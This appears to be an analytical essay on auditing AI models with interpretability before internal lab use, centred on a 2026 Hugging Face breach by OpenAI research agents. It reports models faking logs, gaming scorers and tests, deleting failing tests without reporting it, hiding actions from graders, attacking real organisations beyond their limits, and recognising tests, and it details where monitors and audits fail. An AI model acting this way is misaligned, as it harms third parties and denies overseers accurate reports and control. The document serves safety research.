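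It is also unclear whether OpenAI would have acted on the warning. Its staff had seen actual misbehaviour in late May, which is stronger evidence than a probe reading, and the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand what the messages between agents meant.

A fairly direct way to test all this would be to give an interpretability team a checkpoint of the research model from before 7 July, without mentioning the incident, and see what the team flags. Only OpenAI can arrange this, because the company has encrypted the model and closed it to researchers, including its own.

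### The case that internal use is safe enough

Companies have used frontier models internally for years without a catastrophe. This is evidence that serious harm before release is unlikely, and the Hugging Face incident doesn't overturn it, since the damage was costly but limited and Hugging Face contained it within days. However, for most of that time the models could not have carried out such an attack, so their record is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The damage also depended on what the agents were looking for. Agents with the same access and a more destructive aim could have done much worse, and METR's remit did not cover whether these agents would have gone further in other circumstances.

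The rate of such incidents varies enormously with the set-up. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* reports that six runs affected real organisations, or about one in 23,500. In one of the six, Claude concluded that its target was real and stopped. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a far higher rate. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of AISI's 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. Even at Anthropic's rate, a developer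 that runs models internally at a huge scale can expect some incidents.

Defenders of internal use also point out that only staff have access. This limits misuse by people, but a handful of OpenAI researchers could still start tens of thousands of agents, and no employee asked for the attack.

Companies also keep logs, and OpenAI's were good enough for METR to reconstruct most of what happened. METR estimates that it had a bit over 90% of the relevant agents' activity, with small gaps in most transcripts. In about 7% of transcripts, agents had faked the record of some of their own actions. The fakes METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The agents' stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI maintains in its technical report that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. This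 appears to conflict with METR's report, since METR found altered outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI supplied, unless the two are describing different records.

Someone also has to read the logs. A fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, took place in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, in transcripts that its first search had missed. METR's team had so much material that it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, even though that model had taken part in the attack.

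Finally, a company can switch a model off. OpenAI did so, and METR agrees that stopping internal use ends the risks that come from that use, but it is difficult to know when to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights the alert of 27 June, when on-call staff could have stopped the evaluation but let it run. Once OpenAI decided to shut the models down, doing so took days. It reported the model family shut down by 23 July, then found another checkpoint running on 29 July. The agents had copied private data out of Hugging Face long before then.

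## Whether use in AI research makes early assurance more important

Switching a model off does not undo the work it has already done. If a model drafts a bad contract, a lawyer can usually correct it and the mistake goes no further. Research work is different because the company uses it to build its next model. Pistillo cites a statement from Anthropic that it uses existing Claude models to help develop future ones.

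Charnock and colleagues point out that a misaligned model used in AI research could plant exploitable flaws in code, poison its successor's training data or manipulate safety research. A model compromised by an attacker could do the same. A model with no harmful aims could do milder damage in the same areas by cutting corners.

### Code that trains and tests the next model

Training code determines what data the successor model sees and which behaviour earns a high score, while evaluation code determines what staff believe about the result. Models now write a lot of code at these companies. A Chinese blogger, 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), reports Anthropic's disclosure that Claude had written over 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026 (*AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, "How does AI 'teach itself'?"). It is unclear how much of that code related to training. Researchers at OpenAI have used Codex,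 OpenAI's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases.

OpenAI also advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model, Luna, and had saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the 81-page system card doesn't mention this.

In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview sometimes cut corners in this kind of work. In a task that measured how fast a training program ran, the model moved the relevant computation into a function outside the timed part. In a forecasting task, it found the grader's test set and trained on it. Anthropic caught both tricks and excluded the affected trials. In ordinary use, the model told someone that a training run had finished because it mistook the target number of tokens for the progress so far. If a shortcut like these got into the software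 that tests the next model, the scores would be wrong but look normal.

An interpretability audit is probably least valuable for this channel, because people can read code. If an audit found a disposition to cheat, reviewers would know to look harder, but they would still have to review the code. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose what proportion of changes to their frontier training pipelines a human expert reviews. That number would be more informative here than most audit results.

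### Training data and grades

A developer can have a model write training examples for its successor or score the successor's attempts at a task. People can read the examples and discard bad ones, but a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues suggests this may not be enough.

They gave one model, the teacher, a system prompt that made it obsessed with something, such as cats, and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They then filtered out any output that was not correctly formatted numbers, which removed 23–38% of the data. They fine-tuned a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining sequences without showing it the prompt. The student became more likely to choose cats when asked for its favourite animal. They called this subliminal learning, and also found it with code and written reasoning.

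In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the effect occurred only when the teacher and student shared a base model or already behaved alike. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, note that the effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but that in Qwen, a small open-weight model, it appeared only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. In their own tests, Qwen mentioned wolves in about 9% of answers before training and up to 50% after training on numbers generated by a teacher that favored wolves. For the student that reached 50%, the rate fell to about 13% when they removed the default system prompt that had been present in training.

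They also found that the effect depends on LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Cloud and colleagues had used LoRA for their open-weight models, but OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so it's unclear whether the GPT results also depend on LoRA. Some other researchers, who also saw the effect only with LoRA-like training, think this dependence explains how the effect works and don't regard it as an artifact.

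Subliminal learning is therefore fairly weak evidence about a successor with a new base model and fully retrained weights. It is more relevant to versions that a company fine-tunes from the same base, including a series of checkpoints.

Under the right conditions, the trait can last for many generations. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of Qwen to prefer owls, trained a fresh copy on filtered numbers that the first had generated, and repeated this for ten generations of students. The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer. Students mentioned them in 55.6% of answers in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth, while the untreated model never did in 300 answers. The team chose two of its three teachers because an unusually large share of their output passed the filter, so a typical teacher might pass on less of the trait.

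The team also measured the trait with a probe that tracked how far each student's activations had moved in the direction the teachers' had. With the default system prompt removed, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but the probe score stayed positive on every prompt. This is a good argument for white-box evidence, since a behavioural test in that setting would have found nothing. However, the researchers knew to look for owls and had owl-loving teachers from which to build the probe. Someone auditing a real successor usually wouldn't know which trait to look for or have a model known to have it.

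An auditor examining the student might look for the wrong trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that a teacher's preference can appear in the student as a different preference. Auditing the teacher before it generates any data therefore seems better. In the owl experiment, the trait was strongest in the teacher and took the least skill to find there.

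None of these experiments involved a model that grades. A biased grader needs no hidden signal, because it sets the scores itself.

### Safety research done by the model

Staff can ask a model to run interpretability experiments, label features, search transcripts for bad behaviour or build the tools for the next audit. When Anthropic wanted examples of Mythos Preview's weaknesses as a researcher, it had Claude search internal reports and summarise what it found. People then vetted the examples.

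Human reviewers can catch a model's false examples by checking them against the original, but they are much less likely to notice examples it missed. If a model reads 10,000 transcripts and reports 12 worrying ones, checking those 12 won't reveal any it missed, and reading all the others would defeat the purpose of using the model. METR faced this problem when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to go through the Hugging Face transcripts.

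An unaudited model could also help write the software for its own audit. A team that wants to avoid this has to build its audit tools before the new model arrives, either by hand or with an older model.

### Two overlapping generations

Suppose that a model starts internal use on date I₁ and goes on sale on date R₁, and its successor starts internal use on date I₂. The model does most of its work on the successor between I₁ and I₂, since staff will probably switch to the successor once they can. If its audit is due only at release, the share of that time that has gone by when the results arrive is

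(R₁ − I₁) / (I₂ − I₁).

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 is dated 28 May 2026, and Opus 5 came out 57 days later, on 24 July. Suppose staff started using each model 42 days before release, as they did with Mythos Preview before its announcement.

| Date in 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April | Starts internal work (assumed) | In development |
| 28 May | Released; audit due | In development, with its training data ending that month |
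| 12 June | On sale | Starts internal work (assumed) |
| 24 July | On sale | Released; audit due |

An audit of Opus 4.8 finished on release day would come after 42 of the 57 days (about 74%) in which the model could have worked on Opus 5. If internal use of the two models had begun less than 42 days apart, that whole period would have passed before the audit was due. A company that speeds up its releases without shortening internal use before release therefore gets less and less from an audit at release.

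This example shows only how the timing works. Anthropic's dates don't show which models helped build Opus 5. Opus 4.8 was not the company's most capable model, so a stronger one may have done more of the work.

A late audit would still be useful, but acting on it could require repairs that an audit before first use would avoid. If the audit returned a bad result on 28 May, the company could review the code Opus 4.8 had written and discard the data it had generated. But the successor may already have been trained on that data, and removing its influence would probably mean going back to an earlier checkpoint and repeating the training. Each week of delay makes this more expensive, and a company under commercial pressure might well decide that the result was not bad enough to justify it.

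### How much research models do now

Using models in AI research makes early assurance more important only if they contribute substantially to that research. Anthropic surveyed its technical staff about how much more productive Mythos Preview made them than they would be with no AI at all. Answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about four times. These were staff members' perceptions of their own work. The company estimated that its overall progress had sped up by less than two times, partly because promising ideas also need computing power for large experiments. It estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than staff reported.

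In a separate survey of 18 people about replacing junior researchers, one participant thought Mythos Preview could already substitute for an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of qualifying after three more months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected both numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with participants. Participants rated the model as weak at managing vague, week-long tasks and checking its own work, among other things.

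Staff also tended to overrate the model at first. In its early weeks of internal use, several people claimed it had made a major research contribution by itself. When Anthropic followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than claimed, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified.

An early snapshot of Mythos Preview rediscovered four of five key insights on an unpublished machine learning task from an outside tester, while Claude Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. The tester warned that the task was well suited to automation because it was unusually easy to check.

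*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, in which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training technique. The benchmark was a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after the testers adjusted for its slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Two newer models that had probably seen the original paper in training did better but still fell short of the human method. The test covered only one invention, and the models might have done better or worse on another.

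Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI agents could carry out a whole research project. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, with six days, $3,000 of model usage and GPUs for each. People who had worked on the original papers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, including debugging machines and running hundreds of experiments. But the graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and unconvincing tests. The evidence is limited, because there were only two projects and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. But a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways.

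METR (2026) also judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It considered its own capability measurements too uncertain to rely on and based its judgment partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI. According to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, OpenAI announced in September that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern".

So the models of mid-2026 could do most of the engineering but could not be trusted to run a research programme. That is enough for all three channels, because a model doesn't need good research taste to write a faulty evaluation, generate a training set or miss a worrying transcript. Anthropic seems to agree. It concluded that Mythos Preview could not automate its research, but still applied its threat model for misaligned systems that have extensive access and that staff rely on heavily.

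The two outside studies had different findings about honesty. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and their agents dropped exciting claims that didn't hold up. In Epoch AI's test, both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol left them out. The studies used different models, but I'd guess the task mattered more, since a numerical score is easier to game than an expert's opinion.

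Much of the work on a frontier model also consists of raising a score, so Epoch AI's result is probably the better guide to that work.

### The cost of keeping new models from safety researchers

The same models also speed up interpretability research. A rule that bars use of a new model until auditors finish would keep it from the people who study models and delay the tools that could make audits faster.

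A team loses some work while it waits for a new model, but Anthropic's fourfold figure can overstate the loss, because it compares Mythos Preview with no AI at all and the team still has the old model. Suppose the new model makes the team g times as productive as the old one does. Then a wait of d days loses the team d(1 − 1/g) days of work with the new model. If g were 1.5, a three-week wait would lose one week. Nobody has published a value of g for interpretability, and it could be much higher for some tasks, such as labelling millions of features.

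One answer is to let safety researchers use the model early while everyone else waits. This saves time but opens the third channel, because an unaudited model would be doing safety research. Whether that is acceptable depends on how easily people can check the work. If the model proposes that a certain feature represents deception, researchers can steer the feature and see what changes. They have no similar test for a report that a set of transcripts contains nothing suspicious. Epoch AI's testers had to check every result, which used up some of the time the models were supposed to save.

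Before releasing Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, Anthropic had an internal model, Mythos Preview, review a nearly final draft of the alignment section of the system card. According to allthings.how, Mythos Preview pointed out that staff had put the assessment together under time pressure, that questions about evaluation awareness remained open, and that there was less evidence from internal use than for some earlier releases. Anthropic broadly agreed with these points.

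One of the questions Anthropic had not fully resolved when it released Opus 4.7 came from interpretability. When researchers suppressed the model's internal patterns that represent being tested, deceptive behaviour increased by more than it had in earlier models. natural20's *So Anthropic just launched Opus 4.7* quotes Mythos Preview's review, which lists this finding among the concerns that received the most attention inside the company.

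The review partly supports the case for early access. It was critical, quick to obtain and apparently fair. But staff must already have known that they were short of time, and they had made the white-box finding themselves. Mythos Preview had also already been assessed, since Anthropic had published its system card and still considered it the best-aligned model it had trained. The review therefore better shows what a company can do with a model after an assessment than what it would lose by waiting for one.

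A critical review also doesn't prove that the reviewer is reliable, because a model could repeat the known problems and leave out the others. Even an honest reviewer may not help much. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers noticed many of the flaws that the human experts considered most serious, but listed them among so many minor ones that the agents treated them all alike.

Anthropic could test this by deleting the discussion of a known problem from an old draft, leaving the underlying data in place, and checking whether the model detects the problem. Human reviewers could do the same exercise for comparison.

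## What interpretability can establish before first internal use

An audit before first internal use can leave jailbreaks and most kinds of misuse for later, because outsiders can't reach the model yet. By the first day, the company needs to know whether the model has hidden aims and whether it hides what it does, because staff will soon give it code, credentials and long tasks that nobody watches closely. It also needs to know how readily the model cheats when it gets stuck, which mattered more than any hidden aim in the Hugging Face incident.

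Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes "pervasive" hidden misalignment, which affects the model's behaviour generally, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in certain situations. Anthropic gives four arguments that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, based on its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, the training these models received, and the alignment assessment. The assessment alone supports only "unlikely", and interpretability is just one part of it. Context-dependent misalignment is harder to detect because auditors can study activations only in situations that someone has thought to set up.

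### The steps of an audit

Anthropic described its white-box work on Claude Mythos Preview in enough detail to show which steps a team could finish before staff get access to a model.

| Step | What goes in | Can it start on an earlier checkpoint? |
|---|---|---|
| Record activations | A checkpoint, and transcripts to run through it | Yes, but the team must record again from the version staff will use |
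| Train or adapt the tools | Activations and computing time | Yes, as Anthropic did |
| Label the features | Texts that activate each feature strongly | Yes, with spot checks later |
| Search for signs of deception or test recognition | Labelled features and fresh transcripts | Partly, since training produces transcripts throughout |
| Steer or suppress what the search finds | A direction for each suspect concept, and tests to rerun | Only as a rehearsal |
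| Write the verdict | The white-box results and the behavioural ones | No |

Recording is simple, but the choice of transcripts limits what the audit can find. Anthropic used training episodes, simulated tests and real sessions in which staff worked with the model in Claude Code. Real sessions with a new model don't exist until internal use begins, so an audit before then has to rely on training episodes and simulations, or on replaying requests that staff made to an older model.

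For dictionary learning, Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder, a separate neural network that approximates each list of activations x as a sum of a few directions from a very large set:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a constant, each direction dᵢ corresponds to one feature, and fᵢ is the strength of that feature at that moment. Standard training penalises both the approximation error and the sum of the strengths, so nearly all of the strengths are zero at any one time. Anthropic trained its autoencoder on a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, using a snapshot from post-training. It made its activation verbaliser by retraining an earlier version of Mythos Preview to read the activations one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. This step probably takes the most computing time, so being able to start it before the final model is ready helps a good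 deal.

Labelling every feature in a model would be a huge job. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reports in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so those features would be about 3% of the total at best. An audit can instead start from a list of worrying concepts. For Mythos Preview, an automated pipeline built pairs of examples that differed in a single concept, such as deception, and picked out the features that responded to the difference.

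Anthropic sampled transcripts from post-training and flagged any in which one of these features was more active than in 99% of a reference set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded the uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was only reading about deception or writing fiction about it. People reviewed the most worrying groups. A threshold like this flags about one ordinary transcript in 100, so 100,000 transcripts would produce about 1,000 flags per feature, far more than people could read in a day.

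Researchers steer the model by replacing its activations h with h + αv, where v is the direction they are testing and α is positive to strengthen the concept or negative to suppress it. They repeat the test with random directions because steering in any direction might change the behaviour.

Anthropic does not say how long each step took. Its whole alignment assessment, including all the behavioural tests, took "many hundreds of hours of expert time". Eight hundred hours, for example, would be a 40-hour week for 20 people. The team can do much of this work in parallel and spread it over training, so a well-prepared audit might need only a few days with the final model, provided the earlier work still applies to it.

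Some findings from an early checkpoint won't hold for later ones. Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed over post-training, so a feature that makes one checkpoint more cautious may do something different in the next. Researchers also compared the pretrained and post-trained models on the same unfinished transcripts and found that task cheating and overeager actions had increased the most, while deception and destructive actions had fallen modestly. An audit of a very early checkpoint could therefore have understated the cheating. Feature labels may well stay accurate from one checkpoint to the next, but a team should expect to repeat its steering experiments on the version that staff will use.

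Auditors could save time by studying what has changed since the last audited checkpoint. In 2025, Anthropic compared Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations at different points in training. A similar comparison could show which features to recheck first.

### What the audit of Mythos Preview found

In about 29% of transcripts, Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested, but the rate depends on the unit counted. The 29% is a share of conversations, and Anthropic's long test sessions could each contain dozens of them. Most sessions contained some sign of test recognition, partly because some ended with a debrief that discussed the test openly. Of individual turns, 7.6% showed test recognition, usually unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous.

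For comparison, Anthropic examined 465 real Claude Code sessions with about 2,700 turns and found signs of test recognition in seven turns, or roughly 0.3%. The rate in tests was nearly 30 times as high. This suggests that the verbaliser wasn't finding test recognition everywhere and that the model could often tell tests from ordinary work. The exact rates are less certain, because a verbaliser can invent details and a probe that Anthropic built for the same purpose was noisy, and its results matched the verbaliser's only weakly.

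Anthropic then checked whether recognising a test affected the model's behaviour. Researchers suppressed directions in an early version of the model for recognising a test, for sensitivity to monitoring and for behaving differently when unobserved. They steered the model about as strongly as they could without degrading its output. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mostly because the model helped simulated users with misuse more often. Deception rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with this steering, the model behaved better overall than Claude Opus 4.6 did without steering.

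This is fairly reassuring for internal use because the behaviour that rose most matters least before release, though the same result from the final version would have been more reassuring.

The audit also helped explain the model's misbehavior. In one staff session, an early version was told not to read certain database records. While fixing an unrelated problem, it ran too broad a search and saw the answer to its task. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active. The model submitted the answer anyway and widened its confidence interval to avoid suspicion. It wrote out its reasoning about the interval, so anyone reading the text could have caught the cover-up. The activations mainly added evidence that the search was accidental.

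White-box tools made more difference in two training episodes where the model wrote nothing incriminating. In one, the model used macros (small embedded programs) despite instructions not to, then added an unused variable stating that no macro had been used. The verbaliser's output described the variable as a signal to potential checkers. In the other, the model deleted a test file that its change had broken and didn't mention the deletion in its final report. According to the verbaliser's output, the model was considering a grader at about 10% of the tokens.

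The sparse autoencoder showed no sign of the grader in the second episode, so a team that used only this tool would have missed it. Anthropic suspects the autoencoder was too small to have learned the relevant feature.

Steering also showed that a feature's label can mislead an auditor about how the feature affects behavior. In a session where the model had searched for credentials it wasn't supposed to have, strengthening a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" reduced the searching, because the model refused more often. Suppressing the feature also reduced it, because the model never considered searching. Directions for peaceful and relaxed moods made destructive actions more likely, while directions for frustration and paranoia made them less likely. Anthropic thinks the negative moods led the model to stop and deliberate.

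Later system cards report similar findings. Anthropic concluded in June 2026 that Mythos 5 was aware that its reckless actions were transgressive while it took them, and that it recognized tests to a significant degree, though it did not always say so in writing. Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5 recognized tests in writing significantly more than earlier models did.

When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, the white-box analyses filled about four pages of the system card, compared with about 32 for Mythos Preview. This gives outsiders less to check, although page counts are a poor measure of work and routine methods need less explanation. Anthropic put the analyses under the reliability of the alignment assessment. That placement seems right, because interpretability has so far been more useful for judging how far to trust behavioural tests than for finding hidden aims directly.

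### Audits of models with planted flaws

To measure how often audits miss problems, which these findings don't show, researchers deliberately give a model a flaw and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. Marks and colleagues ran one such exercise in 2025. In Amodei's account, a red team introduced the flaw and several blue teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools.

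So an audit can find a hidden flaw, but the blue teams knew there was something to find, which gave them a reason to keep looking. Someone auditing a new model may find nothing after three days and reasonably conclude that the model has no hidden flaw.

AI agents can repeat an auditing exercise often enough to give a precise success rate, which human teams can't. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent used interpretability and other tools to investigate a model, and identified the model's hidden objective in 13% of its attempts. When Anthropic pooled the findings of many agents, the rate rose to 42%. Individual agents often failed because they settled on a wrong hypothesis early.

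White-box tools have not had a clear advantage in these exercises. Anthropic later compared 13 sets of tools and found that the best were black-box tools that use a second model to write varied prompts for the target. Interpretability tools helped mainly on easier targets. Some tools produced accurate evidence when researchers tested them alone but didn't help the agent, which ignored the tool, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into the right hypothesis. An experienced person might do better with the same evidence but would take longer.

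How researchers planted the flaw also made a large difference. Models that learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations, and training a model to resist discovery made the audit harder still. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether success with planted behaviours carries over to behaviours that arise naturally. A narrow round of fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than months of ordinary training, or just different ones.

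### What a clean result would prove

Suppose the company thinks there is a probability p that a new model has a hidden aim, and that an audit would find the aim with probability s if it existed. If the audit never raises a false alarm, a clean result changes the probability to

p(1 − s) / (1 − ps).

If p is 5%, a value chosen for illustration, an audit as good as the single agent (s = 13%) would reduce it to 4.4%, and one as good as the pooled agents (s = 42%) would reduce it to 3.0%. An audit would have to find nine in ten hidden aims to reduce p to about 0.5%.

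These success rates may be too low for this purpose, because the agents had to identify the hidden objective, while a company could hold a model back on much vaguer evidence of a problem. They may also be too high, because nobody knows how well they apply to objectives that weren't planted. The calculation mainly shows that a clean result is weak evidence until the company knows how often its audit would miss a problem.

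Auditors may also miss the same things their tools miss. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that most of the evaluators came from the same model family as the model they judged, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The same problem applies to Mythos Preview, where Claude sorted the flagged transcripts and the verbaliser was a retrained version of the model under audit. If an early snapshot had a hidden aim, a verbaliser made from it might conceivably fail to describe that aim.

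A clean result still supports the more limited claim that the known signs of deception were rare in these transcripts from this checkpoint, and that suppressing the model's recognition that it was being tested didn't reveal much worse behaviour. Behavioural tests can't establish the second part.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test that gives models the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the benchmark from the Hugging Face incident, along with tempting ways to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after forbidden targets in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. But Transformer, a news site, reports that Astra is remarkably aware of being evaluated, so it may have learned to respect limits or may have recognised the test. Rerunning the test with that recognition suppressed would help show which.

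An audit that finds a problem is easier to act on than one that finds none, because the team can confirm the problem by steering the model or finding the cause. Anthropic traced some of Mythos Preview's aggressive behaviour to specific training data just by searching the data for phrases and commands from the transcripts. An early audit can therefore give a company good reasons to delay internal use, but weaker reasons to begin it.

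### Continuous checks during training and use

Some white-box tools can be used before a full audit. Anthropic repeated its feature search on new samples throughout the post-training of Mythos Preview and fixed some of the training problems that came up. It had not done this at such a scale before. In one flagged episode, the model searched the file system for its scoring criteria while a "strategic manipulation" feature was active. Anthropic never used feature activations as a direct training signal. Rewarding the model for keeping a feature inactive might have taught it to misbehave without activating the feature.

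OpenAI went further in August 2026. Its new system runs activation classifiers, detectors that read the model's internal activity, at every token the model produces. Anything suspicious goes to a series of increasingly powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole course of the activity. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule makes pausing the default, whereas staff had let the evaluations continue after the alert of 27 June.

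OpenAI estimates that the whole monitoring system uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute (the computing power used to run the model) that it monitors, though this varies widely between workloads. The classifiers probably account for a small part of that, because the model has to compute its activations anyway.

Continuous checks have some advantages over an audit. They examine the exact checkpoint that staff are using, with its real permissions, on tasks that no auditor would have invented, so they are well suited to detecting misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. They can also start on the first day of internal use if the classifiers work on the new model, which someone has to test beforehand, ideally on a late checkpoint.

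The classifiers also have gaps that an audit is supposed to fill. A classifier looks for patterns its makers already know about. If the model has an aim that no task has yet triggered, the activations may contain nothing to detect, whereas an auditor can set up a situation designed to bring the aim out. OpenAI's announcement gives no miss rate or false alarm rate for the classifiers, so outsiders can't tell how well they detect even the known patterns.

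Speed is another limit. If an alert takes 30 minutes and staff take another 30 to decide, the model can keep working for an hour after the system first detects a problem. A response within an hour would have helped in the Hugging Face attack, which lasted days, but would have been too late when an early version of Mythos Preview, asked to stop one evaluation, took down all the similar evaluations that other staff were running.

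Monitoring also works only where the company has switched it on. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that monitoring was missing from the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI then widened its monitoring requirement to cover models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol and, for Astra, any use with tools. A model that only grades training data has no tools, so it could fall outside the requirement even though its grades affect how its successor is trained.

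Continuous checks could reasonably substitute for a finished audit where staff can undo the model's work and pause it in time to prevent harm, as with most code on an isolated branch. They are a poor substitute where a single action can do lasting damage, or where the damage would look like ordinary output, such as a slightly biased set of grades. OpenAI also wrote in September that its monitoring safeguards for Astra "cannot replace good alignment of our models as capabilities increase".

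### Anthropic's 2027 goal

In 2025, Amodei set a target for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He expected it would take 5 to 10 years to develop a more complete version, a kind of brain scan for AI with a high chance of finding a wide range of faults. He worried that extremely powerful AI could arrive sooner, as early as 2026 or 2027. He also thought it was too early for governments to mandate such scans, because it wasn't clear what the law should require companies to do.

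*Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a reply to the essay, disputes that interpretability is a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, a view its author once held. So far, the results with planted flaws mostly support the reply.

Interpretability has come into wider use since then. Anthropic first included mechanistic interpretability in the Sonnet 4.5 system card, in September 2025. By February 2026, when it released Opus 4.6, Anthropic was experimenting with verbalisers (then called activation oracles) and with attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another. Two months later it reported on Mythos Preview's unspoken reasoning about graders, which no one could have found by reading the transcripts.

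Interpretability evidence has become more necessary because models' written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling what appears in their reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Transformer reports that OpenAI found Astra could manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information.

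There is much less evidence that interpretability can reliably detect most problems, and that goal looks unlikely to be met early in 2027, which is a few weeks away. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. It had found those incidents by searching old transcripts.

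## Tests run before internal use and what they missed

Anthropic has described one check before internal use in detail, the 24-hour hold on Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. OpenAI has described doing nearly the reverse, giving a few staff a long-running model and withdrawing it when it misbehaved. Both companies discovered the worst behaviour only after the model was available internally. Both have also tried to discover such behaviour sooner by having a new model redo work an older one had already done.

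### The 24-hour test

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview out of agentic tools for a day because it worried that a misaligned model could act against the company from inside the company's systems. It had not done this with earlier models. Staff ran about a dozen assessments in parallel during the hold, and Anthropic names eight of them.

| Assessment | What it could show | White-box evidence |
|---|---|---|
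| Large automated behavioural audit | Whether the model misbehaves in simulated situations | None described |
| The same audit with test recognition suppressed | Whether it behaves worse when it is less aware of a test | Yes, through steering |
| Tests of evading safeguards | Whether it could get past monitors and other controls | None described |
| Sandbagging checks | Whether it underperforms on purpose in tests of dangerous capabilities | None described |
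| Reasoning in a single forward pass | How much it can work out without writing anything down | None described |
| Replay of a week of internal coding prompts | How it handles requests that staff really made | None described |
| Review of recent reinforcement learning | What it had been doing in training | None described |
| Attempts by security specialists to provoke it | Whether it would steal its own weights or the company's root cryptographic keys | None described |

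Only the second clearly depended on interpretability. The interpretability team took part in the exercise, but the extensive white-box work that Anthropic published in April was part of the full assessment, so the hold is weak evidence of what a thorough interpretability audit would have found in February.

The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals (unwanted aims the model pursued consistently) and recommended going ahead. Even under pressure, the model refused to steal weights or keys. In one case it told the user about a malicious system prompt instead of acting on it.

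However, the snapshot was meaningfully better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor flagging it. It could also reason much better within a single forward pass (one run through the network, which produces one token), which made it more plausible that it could plan without leaving a written trace. It sometimes misrepresented its work by claiming to have completed steps it had not, or by submitting proofs it knew to be wrong. Anthropic judged that the model's competence made these problems harder to spot, but that they were still detectable. Research leaders then lifted the block.

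### Behaviour that the test missed

The few dozen significant incidents occurred over the next six weeks. Early versions got around restrictions to finish their tasks, did much more than anyone had asked and, in rare cases, hid what they had done. Anthropic admits that it did not know how much risk these versions posed when it first deployed them.

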